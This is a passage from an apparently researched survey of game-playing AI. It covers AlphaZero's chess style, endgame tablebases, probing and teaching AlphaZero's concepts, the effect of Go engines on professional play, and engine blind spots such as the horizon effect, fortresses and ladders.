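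AlphaZero gave up two pawns for about twenty moves and in return got active pieces, a permanent post for a bishop and a cramped opponent. Neither program could have calculated from move 15 that the pawns would be recovered, because there are far too many possible continuations. The programs differed in how they evaluated the positions in between. At the time, Stockfish's handwritten evaluation deducted points for missing pawns and added points for features such as active pieces. AlphaZero's value network was trained only to predict results, so a missing pawn counted only as far as it had affected results in similar positions. Silver and colleagues likewise describe AlphaZero's evaluation as more fluid and context-dependent than rule-based evaluation. This one game is weaker evidence that the sacrifice was correct, because a better-equipped Stockfish might have defended successfully.

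### How alien the style was

Hassabis described AlphaZero's play as alien, but the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, found much in it that was familiar when they analysed thousands of its games for their book *Game Changer* (2019). In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), Sadler compares analysing the games to finding the secret notebooks of a great player from the past. He says that AlphaZero's pieces swarm around the opposing king, and that it makes its own pieces as mobile as possible while restricting the opponent's. He also finds a "very human sense of consistent purpose" in its play, whereas traditional engines, in his view, can drift when a position offers nothing concrete to calculate. Kasparov says in the same announcement that AlphaZero's dynamic style is much like his own.

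DeepMind chose these quotations to present its own program, but human games support them. Players have offered pawns for quick development for centuries. The pawn AlphaZero offered on move 7 was already an established sacrifice, the Polugaevsky Gambit, named after the Soviet grandmaster Lev Polugaevsky. Many players now associate advancing the rook's pawn with AlphaZero, but the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen often did it decades earlier. Textbooks usually warned against such pawn moves near one's own king unless a clear attack justified them.

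AlphaZero seems to have been new in how much weight it gave to these advantages and how regularly it played for them. Sadler remarks that it imposed its style from a very wide range of openings. Its shogi may break more sharply with human practice. Yoshiharu Habu, one of the game's greatest players, says that AlphaZero sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board, against shogi theory and into apparent danger, yet kept control.

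The best-known games somewhat exaggerate AlphaZero's style. Most of the 1,000 games were draws, and Sadler chose the 20 that DeepMind recommended. Playing a different move from a human also isn't enough to make an engine's style alien. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) calls AlphaZero's style "qualitatively different", but also finds that ordinary Stockfish, limited to various search depths, chose the human player's move only 33 to 41 per cent of the time.

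### Solving an endgame backwards

An endgame tablebase is a table of every legal position with a particular set of pieces, giving the proven result of each. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who also created the operating system Unix, built an early one for king and queen against king and rook. Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, recounts Thompson's explanation of the method, which computer scientists call retrograde analysis. If White is the side trying to win, the program does the following:

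1. It lists every legal position, with White to move and with Black to move.
2. It marks with 0 every position in which Black is checkmated.
3. It marks with 1 every position in which White can move to a 0.
4. It marks with 2 every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to a 1.
5. It marks with 3 every remaining position in which White can move to a 2, and continues in the same way until no position gets a new mark.

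The third step requires only one winning move for White, but the fourth checks all of Black's moves because any of them could be an escape. For example, White might have a king on b6 and a rook on c1, and Black only a king on b8. If it is Black's turn, the only legal move is to a8, and White then mates by moving the rook to c8, so the position gets a 2. With the rook on h1 instead, Black could also move to c8, where White has no immediate mate, so the position stays unmarked for the moment.

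If d is the number of single moves, by either side, until mate, the marks follow two rules:

White to move: d = 1 + the smallest d that White can reach

Black to move: d = 1 + the largest d that Black can reach, if White wins after every Black move

When the process ends, White cannot force a win from any unmarked position. Running it again with the colours exchanged separates the draws from Black's wins. A program with the finished table looks up the positions it can move to and picks the best result, taking the shortest win or the longest defence. It doesn't need to search or evaluate anything.

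Friedel counts 1.9 million positions in Thompson's queen-against-rook table and says that White, the side with the queen, wins more than 90 per cent of them. The highest number in the table is 61 half-moves, or 31 moves by White. This appears to count only the moves needed to capture the rook, since mate can take up to 35. Some tables stop counting at the next decisive capture because the rest of the win is already known.

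A table of results also does not rank one draw above another. Thompson told Friedel that his program would sometimes give up a material advantage in a drawn position, since the result stayed the same. A human opponent would take this for a blunder.

### Experts against the tables

Thompson brought the table to a computing conference in Toronto in 1977. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) describes the table's construction as the ultimate in "hammer and tongs" methods. Masters knew that the queen should win, and they normally won with it against people. At Toronto, Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess, and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day played the queen's side against the table and repeatedly failed to win.

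Walter Browne, a US champion, also failed to win within 50 moves, starting from one of the longest wins in the table. Friedel later got Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov, then the two best players in the world, to try together in the press room at a tournament in Brussels, and they failed too. Their attempt was hurried and came after a day's play, so it is weaker evidence than the Toronto games. All of these players knew the position was won, but their usual winning methods did not cover the table's defenses.

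Peter Leko, later one of the world's best players, soon learned to beat the table's defence when he was 14. While staying with Friedel, he lost the same challenge one evening, lay awake working out a method in his head, and won at breakfast with what Friedel calls flawless play. So the defence was strange to the masters, but a human could understand it. Leko's task was also easier than that of the table's own program, because he only had to win, not find the shortest win on every move.

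In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defence for a knight against two bishops, with the knight near a corner. Later authors generally took it for a fortress, a position that the stronger side cannot break into, and this opinion stood for more than a century until Thompson computed the ending in 1983. John Roycroft, a British endgame specialist, published the findings in his magazine *EG*. The bishops can force the defender out of the supposed fortress and win from most positions, though capturing the knight may take 66 moves.

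A player with time to prepare could use Roycroft and Thompson's findings in a real game. *A Database as a Second* describes a game between the Dutch grandmaster Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman of England at the 1992 Linares tournament. They adjourned in a position that could lead to this ending. Timman studied the published computer analysis during the break and won. According to the article, the tables had otherwise made little difference to grandmaster play.

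ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* presents one of the longer wins, which takes 262 moves with a king, rook and knight against a king and two knights. The title gives the number of positions with White to move in this ending, of which White wins about 70 per cent. An earlier solution from the same position, calculated to the first decisive capture instead of to mate, has no captures until move 243. A reader who stops at move 100 would have trouble finding any sign that White is closer to winning. Tournament rules would normally end the game as a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

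The wins are even longer in the seven-piece tables, which researchers at Moscow State University completed in 2012. The longest forced mate takes 549 moves. Friedel calls the play of such programs completely incomprehensible. A chess writer who played through some of the six-piece solutions thought a grandmaster would handle these endings no better than someone who had learned the rules the day before. Both are impressions, not tests like the one in Toronto, and both concern the shortest wins. Some slower wins might be easier to follow, but nobody seems to have found a method for the 262-move ending comparable to the one Leko found overnight.

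### Michie's human window

After their defeats, Berliner and Day asked for the key ideas behind the table's defence. Thompson had none, because the table held only positions and moves. The British AI researcher Donald Michie saw this as a general problem. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) asked how accurate and fast a program was and whether its user could understand it.

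van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, explain his idea by comparing two extreme ways to play an endgame perfectly. One is the complete table. A person could use it if someone printed it like a telephone directory, but the entries would give no reason for any move. The other is a very small program that contains the rules of chess and searches every continuation to the end. A person can understand that program completely but cannot carry it out, because it involves far too many positions. Michie called the first executable by humans but not intelligible to them, and the second intelligible but not executable. The human window is the range of methods between them that are both.

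Some methods for queen against rook fall inside the window. An expert can divide the ending into stages, such as forcing the enemy king to the edge of the board, and search only far enough to complete each stage. Another method groups positions by features that a player can recognise and gives one rule for each group. Both take less memory than the full table and far less calculation than the full search. Researchers don't know whether every ending has such a method, and Michie wanted them to settle it case by case.

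He thought the question mattered outside chess, and used a Dutch steel mill as his example. In the 1970s the company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control but kept human operators to override the computer if it malfunctioned. The operators could not understand what the system was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working well, and after they had learned not to, they failed to intervene when they should have.

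AlphaZero's sacrifice and the 262-move win both look inhuman, but players can learn more from the sacrifice that applies to other positions. It rests on a principle they had underrated: active pieces and a restricted opponent can be worth two pawns for a long time, even without an immediate attack. A player who understands this can use it in another game. In the long endgame, no known principle connects one move to the next, so someone who has memorised the first hundred moves has learned little about the same ending with one knight on a different square.

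The short principle "choose the move that leads to the quickest forced mate" determines every entry in the table, but players can't apply it at the board. They lack a principle that is both short enough to remember and usable during a game. The history of these endings shows how easily people can mistake a missing explanation for an impossible one, since Berliner and Day could not win with the queen but Leko could.

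AlphaZero may play moves of both kinds. Its training did not require the weights in its neural network to correspond to ideas a player could state. Sadler and Regan could explain many of its games, but a good explanation after the game may leave out much of what made the network rate a move highly. Researchers have since looked for human concepts inside the network.

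## How much of a program's knowledge matches human concepts or can be taught

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so any human concepts in its network probably reflect the game itself and not just human tradition. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the network for concepts chess players already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters. In Go, records of professional games show how much human play has changed since AlphaGo.

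### Finding known concepts with linear probes

AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 layers. Each layer passes 16,384 numbers, called activations, to the next, and none of these numbers has a label such as "king safety".

McGrath and colleagues treated a concept as any rule that gives every position a number. For example, the rule for the bishop pair gives 1 if a player has bishops on both colours of square, and 0 otherwise. They took some rules from the handwritten evaluation function of Stockfish 8, including those for king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), and wrote 116 more themselves. A linear probe then tries to recover the concept's value from the activations of one layer:

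estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

Here the z's are the activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, a function turns the sum into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They then tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. They did not change AlphaZero's network. A probe that recovers the concept perfectly scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing scores 0.

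A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the network's activations. It is too simple to work out king safety from the placement of the pieces, so if it can predict king safety from the activations, the network must have done most of the computation. McGrath and colleagues checked this by fitting the same probes to the raw position and to an untrained network. In both cases, the probes scored low on many concepts.

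They repeated the procedure for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's million training steps. Many scores stayed low until about step 32,000 and then rose quickly. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that from step 64,000 a probe halfway through the network accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall evaluation. Other probes could detect whether a player could capture the opposing queen, or whether the opponent threatened mate in one. To detect a mate threat, the network must calculate at least one move ahead without tree search.

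The concepts also began to matter in an order that a chess teacher would recognise. McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's value estimates from a few human concepts and tracked the weight of each during training. Material counted from about training step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from about step 32,000. By step 128,000, the weights of the individual pieces were close to the textbook values. Before seeing these measurements, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, compared games between successive versions and found a similar order. The step-16,000 version lost material in exchanges it had misevaluated, while the step-32,000 version was weak mainly in evaluating attacks on the king.

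AlphaZero's openings developed differently from those of human players. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players took centuries to explore the alternatives. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Its final preferences also depended partly on chance. McGrath and colleagues compared four copies that differed only in their random starting weights. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, two copies gave the Berlin Defence a probability of about 90 per cent before search, although masters had long thought it slightly inferior. The other two gave nearly as much to the traditional reply. Chess theorists now consider the replies about equal, so a human who studied only one copy could easily think it had discovered the better reply, when its preference came from chance in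 training.

### What a successful probe does not prove

A probe finds a correlation, so it may have detected something that usually accompanies the concept. Even if the network represents the concept, it may not use it to choose a move.

Stockfish's evaluation function and AlphaZero's network agree in most positions, but they don't measure quite the same thing. Among the largest errors of a probe trained to predict Stockfish's evaluation from AlphaZero's network were 12 positions that the probe rated much better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture that is about to happen because its search follows a series of captures to its end, but AlphaZero's network has to take the capture into account.

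Low scores are also hard to interpret. Many of the concepts the probes failed to recover involved pawns. The network may not represent these concepts, or it may spread them over so many activations that the penalty on the probes' weights hides them. Scores for threats and some measures of material rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, perhaps because the network had already used the information or combined it with something else. The drop for material at least fits the way AlphaZero will play on with fewer pawns.

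The study can't show what fraction of AlphaZero's knowledge is human. A score of 0.75 measures how much of a human concept can be recovered from the network, not how much of the network consists of human concepts. The researchers also chose every concept in advance and tested them on positions from human games, so the probes could not have found an idea that players had no name for. The probes did find a large overlap with human concepts, which makes it unlikely that AlphaZero's chess is entirely unlike human chess.

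### Searching for concepts that human games lack

Schut and colleagues first looked for evidence that AlphaZero might know something people don't. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmaster games through AlphaZero's network, and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied for each set. In layer 19, near the end of the main network, AlphaZero's games gave 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The raw positions gave nearly equal counts, 728 and 730. The researchers call the count an informal proxy for the number of concepts. Some of the extra directions may have nothing to do with playing well, so the 5 per cent difference is not an estimate of how much AlphaZero knows that people don't.

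To extract individual concepts, they took two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, and collected positions in which the two preferred different moves. For each position, AlphaZero's search tree contains the line it thinks best and others it has rejected. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line. The researchers therefore looked for a list of weights v, called a concept vector, that satisfies

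v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for the same in a rejected line. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, as a probe does. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. The method chooses the vector whose weights have the smallest total size while still meeting the conditions, which keeps most of the weights at zero. The calculation has to exclude a vector of all zeros, which would meet the conditions trivially. Comparing the preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different points makes an accidental fit less likely.

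The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) first tested its method on known concepts. It reports that vectors for standard strategic themes gave the right ordering in about 92 per cent of unseen cases, and vectors for Stockfish's evaluation terms in about 76 per cent. Adding a theme's vector to the activations also helped AlphaZero's policy network solve puzzles on that theme. This result is better evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that changing the activations changes the moves.

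Most of the vectors the method finds are of no use for teaching. Some stand for familiar ideas and others fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

1. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples brought it to a level that self-play had taken at least 10,000 training steps to reach. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
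2. **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in the human games, and then from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1 per cent.

Fewer than 2 per cent of candidates passed both filters. Most of the rest failed the first, which did not test for novelty, so they were not necessarily ideas people already had. The second filter compares vectors with the games grandmasters have played, not with everything they know, and a player may understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

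### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, who later became world champion. Each first tried to find the best move in puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts, again four per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

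| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25 per cent) | 24 of 51 (47 per cent) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four on a concept that involved improving one's own pieces while provoking small weaknesses. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreated it to e3. In one of the lines AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and continues developing. This sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn is on h6, but lost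 if it isn't. Provoking a pawn move is an old trick, which the grandmaster called clever, but the long-term queen sacrifice it prepared was much less familiar.

Another concept involved playing for space and active pieces while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed it in a later one, expecting the opponent to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that people rank familiar considerations differently from AlphaZero. Chess players learn early to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety, and these rules influence which moves they look at, while AlphaZero had no such rules. On this account, much of what is new in AlphaZero's play is how it combines and ranks known ideas.

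The study's main weakness is that it had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts and then took the same final test. The student network's test included such a comparison, but without one for the grandmasters, it is unclear whether they learned the concepts or just learned that these puzzles tend to have strange answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unusual moves every day. They assigned the puzzles to the two rounds at random, but with four puzzles per concept, it is quite possible that one round was harder by chance. The scores may also understate the learning, since the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

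The published standard error also looks too small. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that minimum. However, the calculation treats the results for the 13 concepts as independent, and they came from only four people.

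The researchers present the result as a proof of concept, which makes it plausible that the world's best players can learn something from AlphaZero that they did not already apply. How much more they could learn is unknown, because the first filter removed everything that a weaker network could not learn from examples. The researchers also could not fully describe what they had taught, and they admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common.

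### What changed in professional Go

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to estimate the chance of winning after the professional's move and after KataGo's own choice. They scored a move's quality as 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if KataGo's move gives a 52 per cent chance of winning and the professional's gives 49, the quality is 97.

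The average quality of Go play changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. The review *Computers and chess masters* cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which the improvement began after a free engine was released in early 2017 and levelled off at about two percentage points within two years. Younger players gained more. The review also describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly while their peers did. This makes it much more likely that the programs caused the improvement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) also found that players seem to benefit from seeing a program's reasoning. Unlike a record of AlphaGo's games, an engine on a player's own computer shows the lines behind each move.

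To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in the database. They counted a game as more novel the earlier this move came. After AlphaGo, these moves came earlier than expected from the previous trend. Before AlphaGo, they had been on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, they improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the difference to about 0.1 points.

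However, a game has only one such move, and its extra improvement averages less than 0.01 points per move over 60 moves. Novelty can explain much of the overall gain only if leaving known move sequences early led to positions that players then handled better. Shin and colleagues leave open whether this happened.

Professionals might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

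- They removed the 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the rest still rose.
- They looked at later stages of the opening. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had left all earlier ones behind, but moves 21 to 50 improved too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice. These also improved.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. If players had been copying such games, their moves would no longer have counted as new, yet the rise in novelty hardly changed.

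These tests rule out copied openings as the full explanation, but they are less able to rule out memorised corner sequences, because a sequence copied from a program can appear in a board position that nobody has seen before. Players still have to judge when the sequence fits, so the results probably reflect both memorised patterns and better judgement, in unknown proportions.

Human play had also been moving towards the programs' style before they existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites an analysis in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed 300 years of games. Its moves matched the human moves more often in later games, with a steep rise from 2017. This suggests that the programs sped up an existing trend as well as adding new ideas. But humans have not learned most of what makes the programs strong, since the world's top-ranked player still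 needed two handicap stones against KataGo in 2026.

### Tracing the reasoning of newer chess networks

Recent research on Leela Chess Zero tries to follow its calculations as well as name its concepts. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines a version with 15 layers and about 109 million adjustable numbers. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a word. To test directly whether particular activations affect the choice of move, researchers can run the network on two slightly different positions, copy activations from one run into the other, and see whether the preferred move changes.

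Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network without tree search and found evidence that it had learned to look ahead. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later study of a chess network, concludes that learned priors override this look-ahead. If so, a network may calculate a good continuation internally and still rank another move higher, so finding the calculation would not be enough to predict its play.

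Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced parts of Leela with simpler, more readable components. This let them trace some tactical considerations through the network and confirm them by intervening. They also found signs that it considers several possibilities in parallel, but they still describe the internal computation of such networks as "largely opaque". *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions one component of a small chess network, Maia-3, that seems to suppress aimless knight moves. None of this work measures how much of a network's playing strength the explanations account for.

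Concepts that work in ordinary chess may also depend on familiar arrangements of the pieces. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a network with 270 million parameters that plays without search at a rating of about 2,750. Its strength falls towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start but keeps the way they move. This network learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of self-play, so AlphaZero may not have the same weakness.

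## Mistakes that come from limited search and from the goal of winning

A program whose best moves puzzle grandmasters may also misjudge a position that a beginner understands. Sometimes its search stops too early or never reaches the move that matters. Other mistakes come from its goal, under which a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. Programmers have largely fixed some of these faults, but strong chess engines still misjudge many locked positions.

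### The horizon effect

Hans Berliner, a correspondence chess champion, named the horizon effect in 1973. A program that searches to a fixed depth cannot distinguish a loss it has prevented from one it has only postponed beyond that depth. If postponing the loss requires a sacrifice, the program may make the sacrifice and then suffer the loss as well.

Suppose White has a king on g1, a bishop on a7 and pawns on e4, f3, g2 and h2. Black has a king on c7, a knight on f6 and pawns on b6, f7, g7 and h7. Material is level and it is White's turn, but the bishop is trapped. It can only go to b8 or take the pawn on b6, and the black king guards both squares. Black threatens to move the king to b7 and then take the bishop. White can at least take the b6 pawn first, losing a bishop for a pawn, or two points.

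Now suppose White is a program that searches exactly four half-moves and counts material at the end. It finds that if it plays a quiet move, Black takes the bishop on the fourth half-move. But if it pushes a pawn to e5, attacking the knight, Black has to use a move to retreat the knight to d7. White then protects the pawn, the black king reaches b7, and the search ends with the bishop still on the board. The program scores this line as level, so it pushes the pawn.

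On the next turn, the bishop is in the same danger. The program pushes the pawn to e6, attacking the knight again, and Black takes the pawn. White loses one point within four half-moves, which looks better than losing two. White then has no useful threats left and has to give up the bishop for the b6 pawn after all, losing three points in total instead of two.

Engines have long used a partial remedy called quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth while there are captures to resolve, so that the program does not stop halfway through an exchange of queens. It would not help in this example, where the search ends with White to move and no exchange in progress. Engines avoid such mistakes mainly by searching much further ahead, but they can still miss what lies beyond the new limit.

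*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from the 2004 world championship match between Kramnik and Peter Leko. While preparing for the eighth game, Kramnik relied on an engine that showed him winning. According to the account it quotes, Leko let his engine calculate for longer and found that his own attack on the king would arrive first. Leko won the game. Current engines solve that position easily, but the Dutch grandmaster Anish Giri says similar cases are the reason top players rent powerful computers to prepare.

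Extra time also helps on Hard Talkchess, a collection of 200 positions that enthusiasts assembled because engines had trouble with them. Zahavy and colleagues found that Stockfish 15 solved 80 per cent of them with two minutes per move and 88 per cent with 20 minutes. So the horizon effect still occurs in current engines, but only in positions selected for their difficulty or at depths that few humans could reach.

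### Fortresses and the Penrose position

Searching further helps much less in a fortress, a position where the stronger side cannot break through. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose composed the best-known test, which his institute published in 2017. White has only a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, worth 33 points against White's four.

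Most of Black's pieces and pawns cannot move. The king stands on a6, the queen on a5, the rooks on a4 and b5, and the pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5, where they block one another or run into White's pawns. Only the three bishops can move, and they all move on dark squares. White's pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishops can never attack them. The white king can keep moving on light squares until the 50-move rule ends the game as a draw.

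White's pawns on b3 and c4 can each capture one of Black's rooks, but either capture lets Black's pieces out and loses. Black must keep a bishop guarding c7, or White's most advanced pawn may promote to a queen. Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) quotes Penrose's explanation that Black can keep the bishops together so that the white king cannot capture them, and neither side can make progress.

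The Penrose Institute thought an average player should be able to see the draw. In ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, the institute's co-founder James Tagg reported that the engine Fritz made three quarters of a billion calculations, looked 20 moves ahead and still gave the wrong result.

Counting material is misleading here because the usual piece values are meant for pieces that can be used, and this queen will never move unless White releases it. A program could subtract points for trapped pieces, but it would have to determine that they are trapped permanently, since a temporarily blocked queen may soon be the strongest piece on the board.

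Searching deeper returns the same misleading evaluation, because Black is still 29 points ahead after 20 moves of shuffling. Repeating a position would give a draw, but Black can avoid that by rearranging the bishops. The 50-move rule would also give a draw, but the search would have to follow 100 half-moves without a capture to reach it. Black has 19 legal moves in the starting position, so the number of lines grows enormously with depth.

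The number of different positions is much smaller. If the blocked pieces stay where they are, one bishop and the white king can form at most 2,600 positions, counting whose turn it is. Two bishops allow about 32,000, and three about 250,000. In zenpawn's forum thread *Penrose Puzzle*, a participant found that the engine Komodo identified the draw immediately when he removed two of the bishops, possibly because a search can cover 2,600 positions very quickly. A human can easily see that the extra bishops make no difference.

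Zahavy and colleagues saw the same pattern with a browser version of Stockfish, which recognised the draw when Black had one bishop but not two. It recognised the draw again when three pawns replaced the second bishop, which kept the total value of Black's material the same, but failed when Black had a fourth pawn. The researchers suspect that engines misjudge these positions beyond some threshold of material, though the extra pawn also adds new positions to search.

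An engine can evaluate a position wrongly and still play the right move. Datta, in *CHESS#1244*, points out that an engine defending Penrose's position finds the right moves and draws, even though it evaluates its position as lost, because it scores every alternative even lower. People who tried the puzzle on other programs got the same result. Penrose's position is therefore good evidence that engines evaluate fortresses badly, but it gives little reason to think a human could beat an engine from there.

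### How Nakamura used a locked position to beat Rybka

The misjudgement can lose a program the game when it leads the program to refuse a draw. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of the time, in a blitz game. *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes how he invited the engine to advance its pawns and gain space until the pawns blocked the whole board. He then gave up both rooks, which increased Rybka's apparent advantage but gave it no way through the blocked pawns.

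As the 50-move limit approached, Rybka could either allow a draw, which engines normally score as zero, or advance a pawn to restart the count. It chose the advance because it evaluated its position as well ahead. This was a serious mistake, because it opened a position in which Rybka had been safe. Short of time, the engine then missed a fortress, and Nakamura broke through. He promoted most of his pawns to bishops as a joke at the engine's expense and gave checkmate on move 271.

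According to michechess89 in *Nakamura CRUSHES Rybka in 271 Moves (+ Video)*, each player had three minutes for the entire game, with no time added per move. Nakamura averaged about two thirds of a second per move. He could move that fast because for much of the game he only had to shuffle pieces behind a closed wall, while Rybka spent its time searching for a breakthrough that did not exist. Rybka might have done better in a slow game.

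Zahavy and colleagues report that Nakamura more recently used similar tactics to draw with Mittens, a Chess.com bot, but that such successes have become rarer as engines have improved. An engine can avoid Rybka's mistake without recognising fortresses in general, for instance by searching deeply enough to find that the pawn advance loses.

### A team of AlphaZero players

Zahavy and colleagues tested whether a varied group of players would solve more of the positions that are hard for a single AlphaZero. They trained ten players within one network, with an extra input to select the player. Nine were rewarded both for winning and for reaching positions where the pieces were arranged differently from those of the most similar teammate. The tenth, player 0, was rewarded only for winning. For each puzzle, all ten searched the position separately, and a rule then used their value estimates to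 choose one answer.

The Penrose set has 53 positions, including two by Penrose, variations on them and fortresses from endgame literature. An answer counts as correct if the program's evaluation after search is close to the position's true result, so the test does not measure whether the program would play the right move. In the Hard Talkchess set, the program has to find the right move. The chess engines had 20 minutes per move, and the AlphaZero players 100 million search steps.

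| Player | Penrose set, per cent | Hard Talkchess, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 15 | 57 | 88 |
| Crystal | 58 | 88 |
| AlphaZero | 45 | 66 |
| Player 0 alone | 50 | 68 |
| Team, with an answer chosen by rule | 50 | 78 |
| Team, if one correct player is enough | 55 | 84 |

The team did better than AlphaZero on both sets, but only the Hard Talkchess results show a clear benefit from choosing among the players. On the Penrose set, player 0 alone did as well as the team and led AlphaZero by fewer than three positions. These figures come from one training run per system, so part of the difference may be luck. In smaller tests with three training runs, choosing among the players added about three percentage points on the Penrose set, which is encouraging but leaves most of the difficulty unsolved.

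Crystal, a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses, still failed on about four positions in ten. Ten times as much thinking time raised Stockfish 15's score on the Penrose set from 42 to 57 per cent, while a hundred times as much search raised AlphaZero's only from 41 to 45 per cent. More search helps with some fortresses, presumably those where it can exhaust the possibilities. Newer engines may score higher, but their developers have little reason to focus on fortresses, since checking every position for one would slow the engine down in every game without one.

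AlphaZero can learn to solve these positions if it trains on them. Zahavy and colleagues trained a version that solved fewer than 4 per cent of the Penrose set. They then started half of its self-play games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, and it solved 96 per cent. When they also started some games with the 50-move count already advanced, so that the draw came sooner, it solved 100 per cent.

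AlphaZero's success on new positions depended on how similar they were to the ones it had trained on. After training on 36 positions selected at random, it solved 88 per cent of the other 17. But when the training set excluded Penrose's original position and all its variations, it solved only 12 per cent of those. It had learned about particular kinds of blocked position without acquiring a general idea of a fortress. These results suggest that AlphaZero had originally failed on such positions because its games had rarely or never produced them, a more ordinary explanation than the one Penrose hoped for, which was that the puzzle would reveal something unique about the human brain.

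### Ladders in Go

A ladder is a series of forced moves that can capture a group by chasing it across the board. Beginners learn to read ladders early because each side usually has only one sensible move at a time.

In this example of a ladder, points are given as column and row, counted from one corner. White has a stone on 4-4, and Black has stones on 3-4, 3-5 and 4-3. Black plays 5-4, leaving White's stone with one liberty at 4-5. White extends there and now has two liberties, 4-6 and 5-5. Black plays 4-6, White extends to 5-5, and Black plays 6-5, leaving White with one liberty again. The stones form a diagonal staircase. When White reaches the far corner, an extension no longer gains a second liberty, and Black captures. The sequence from 5-4 to the capture takes 59 moves, and White loses 30 stones.

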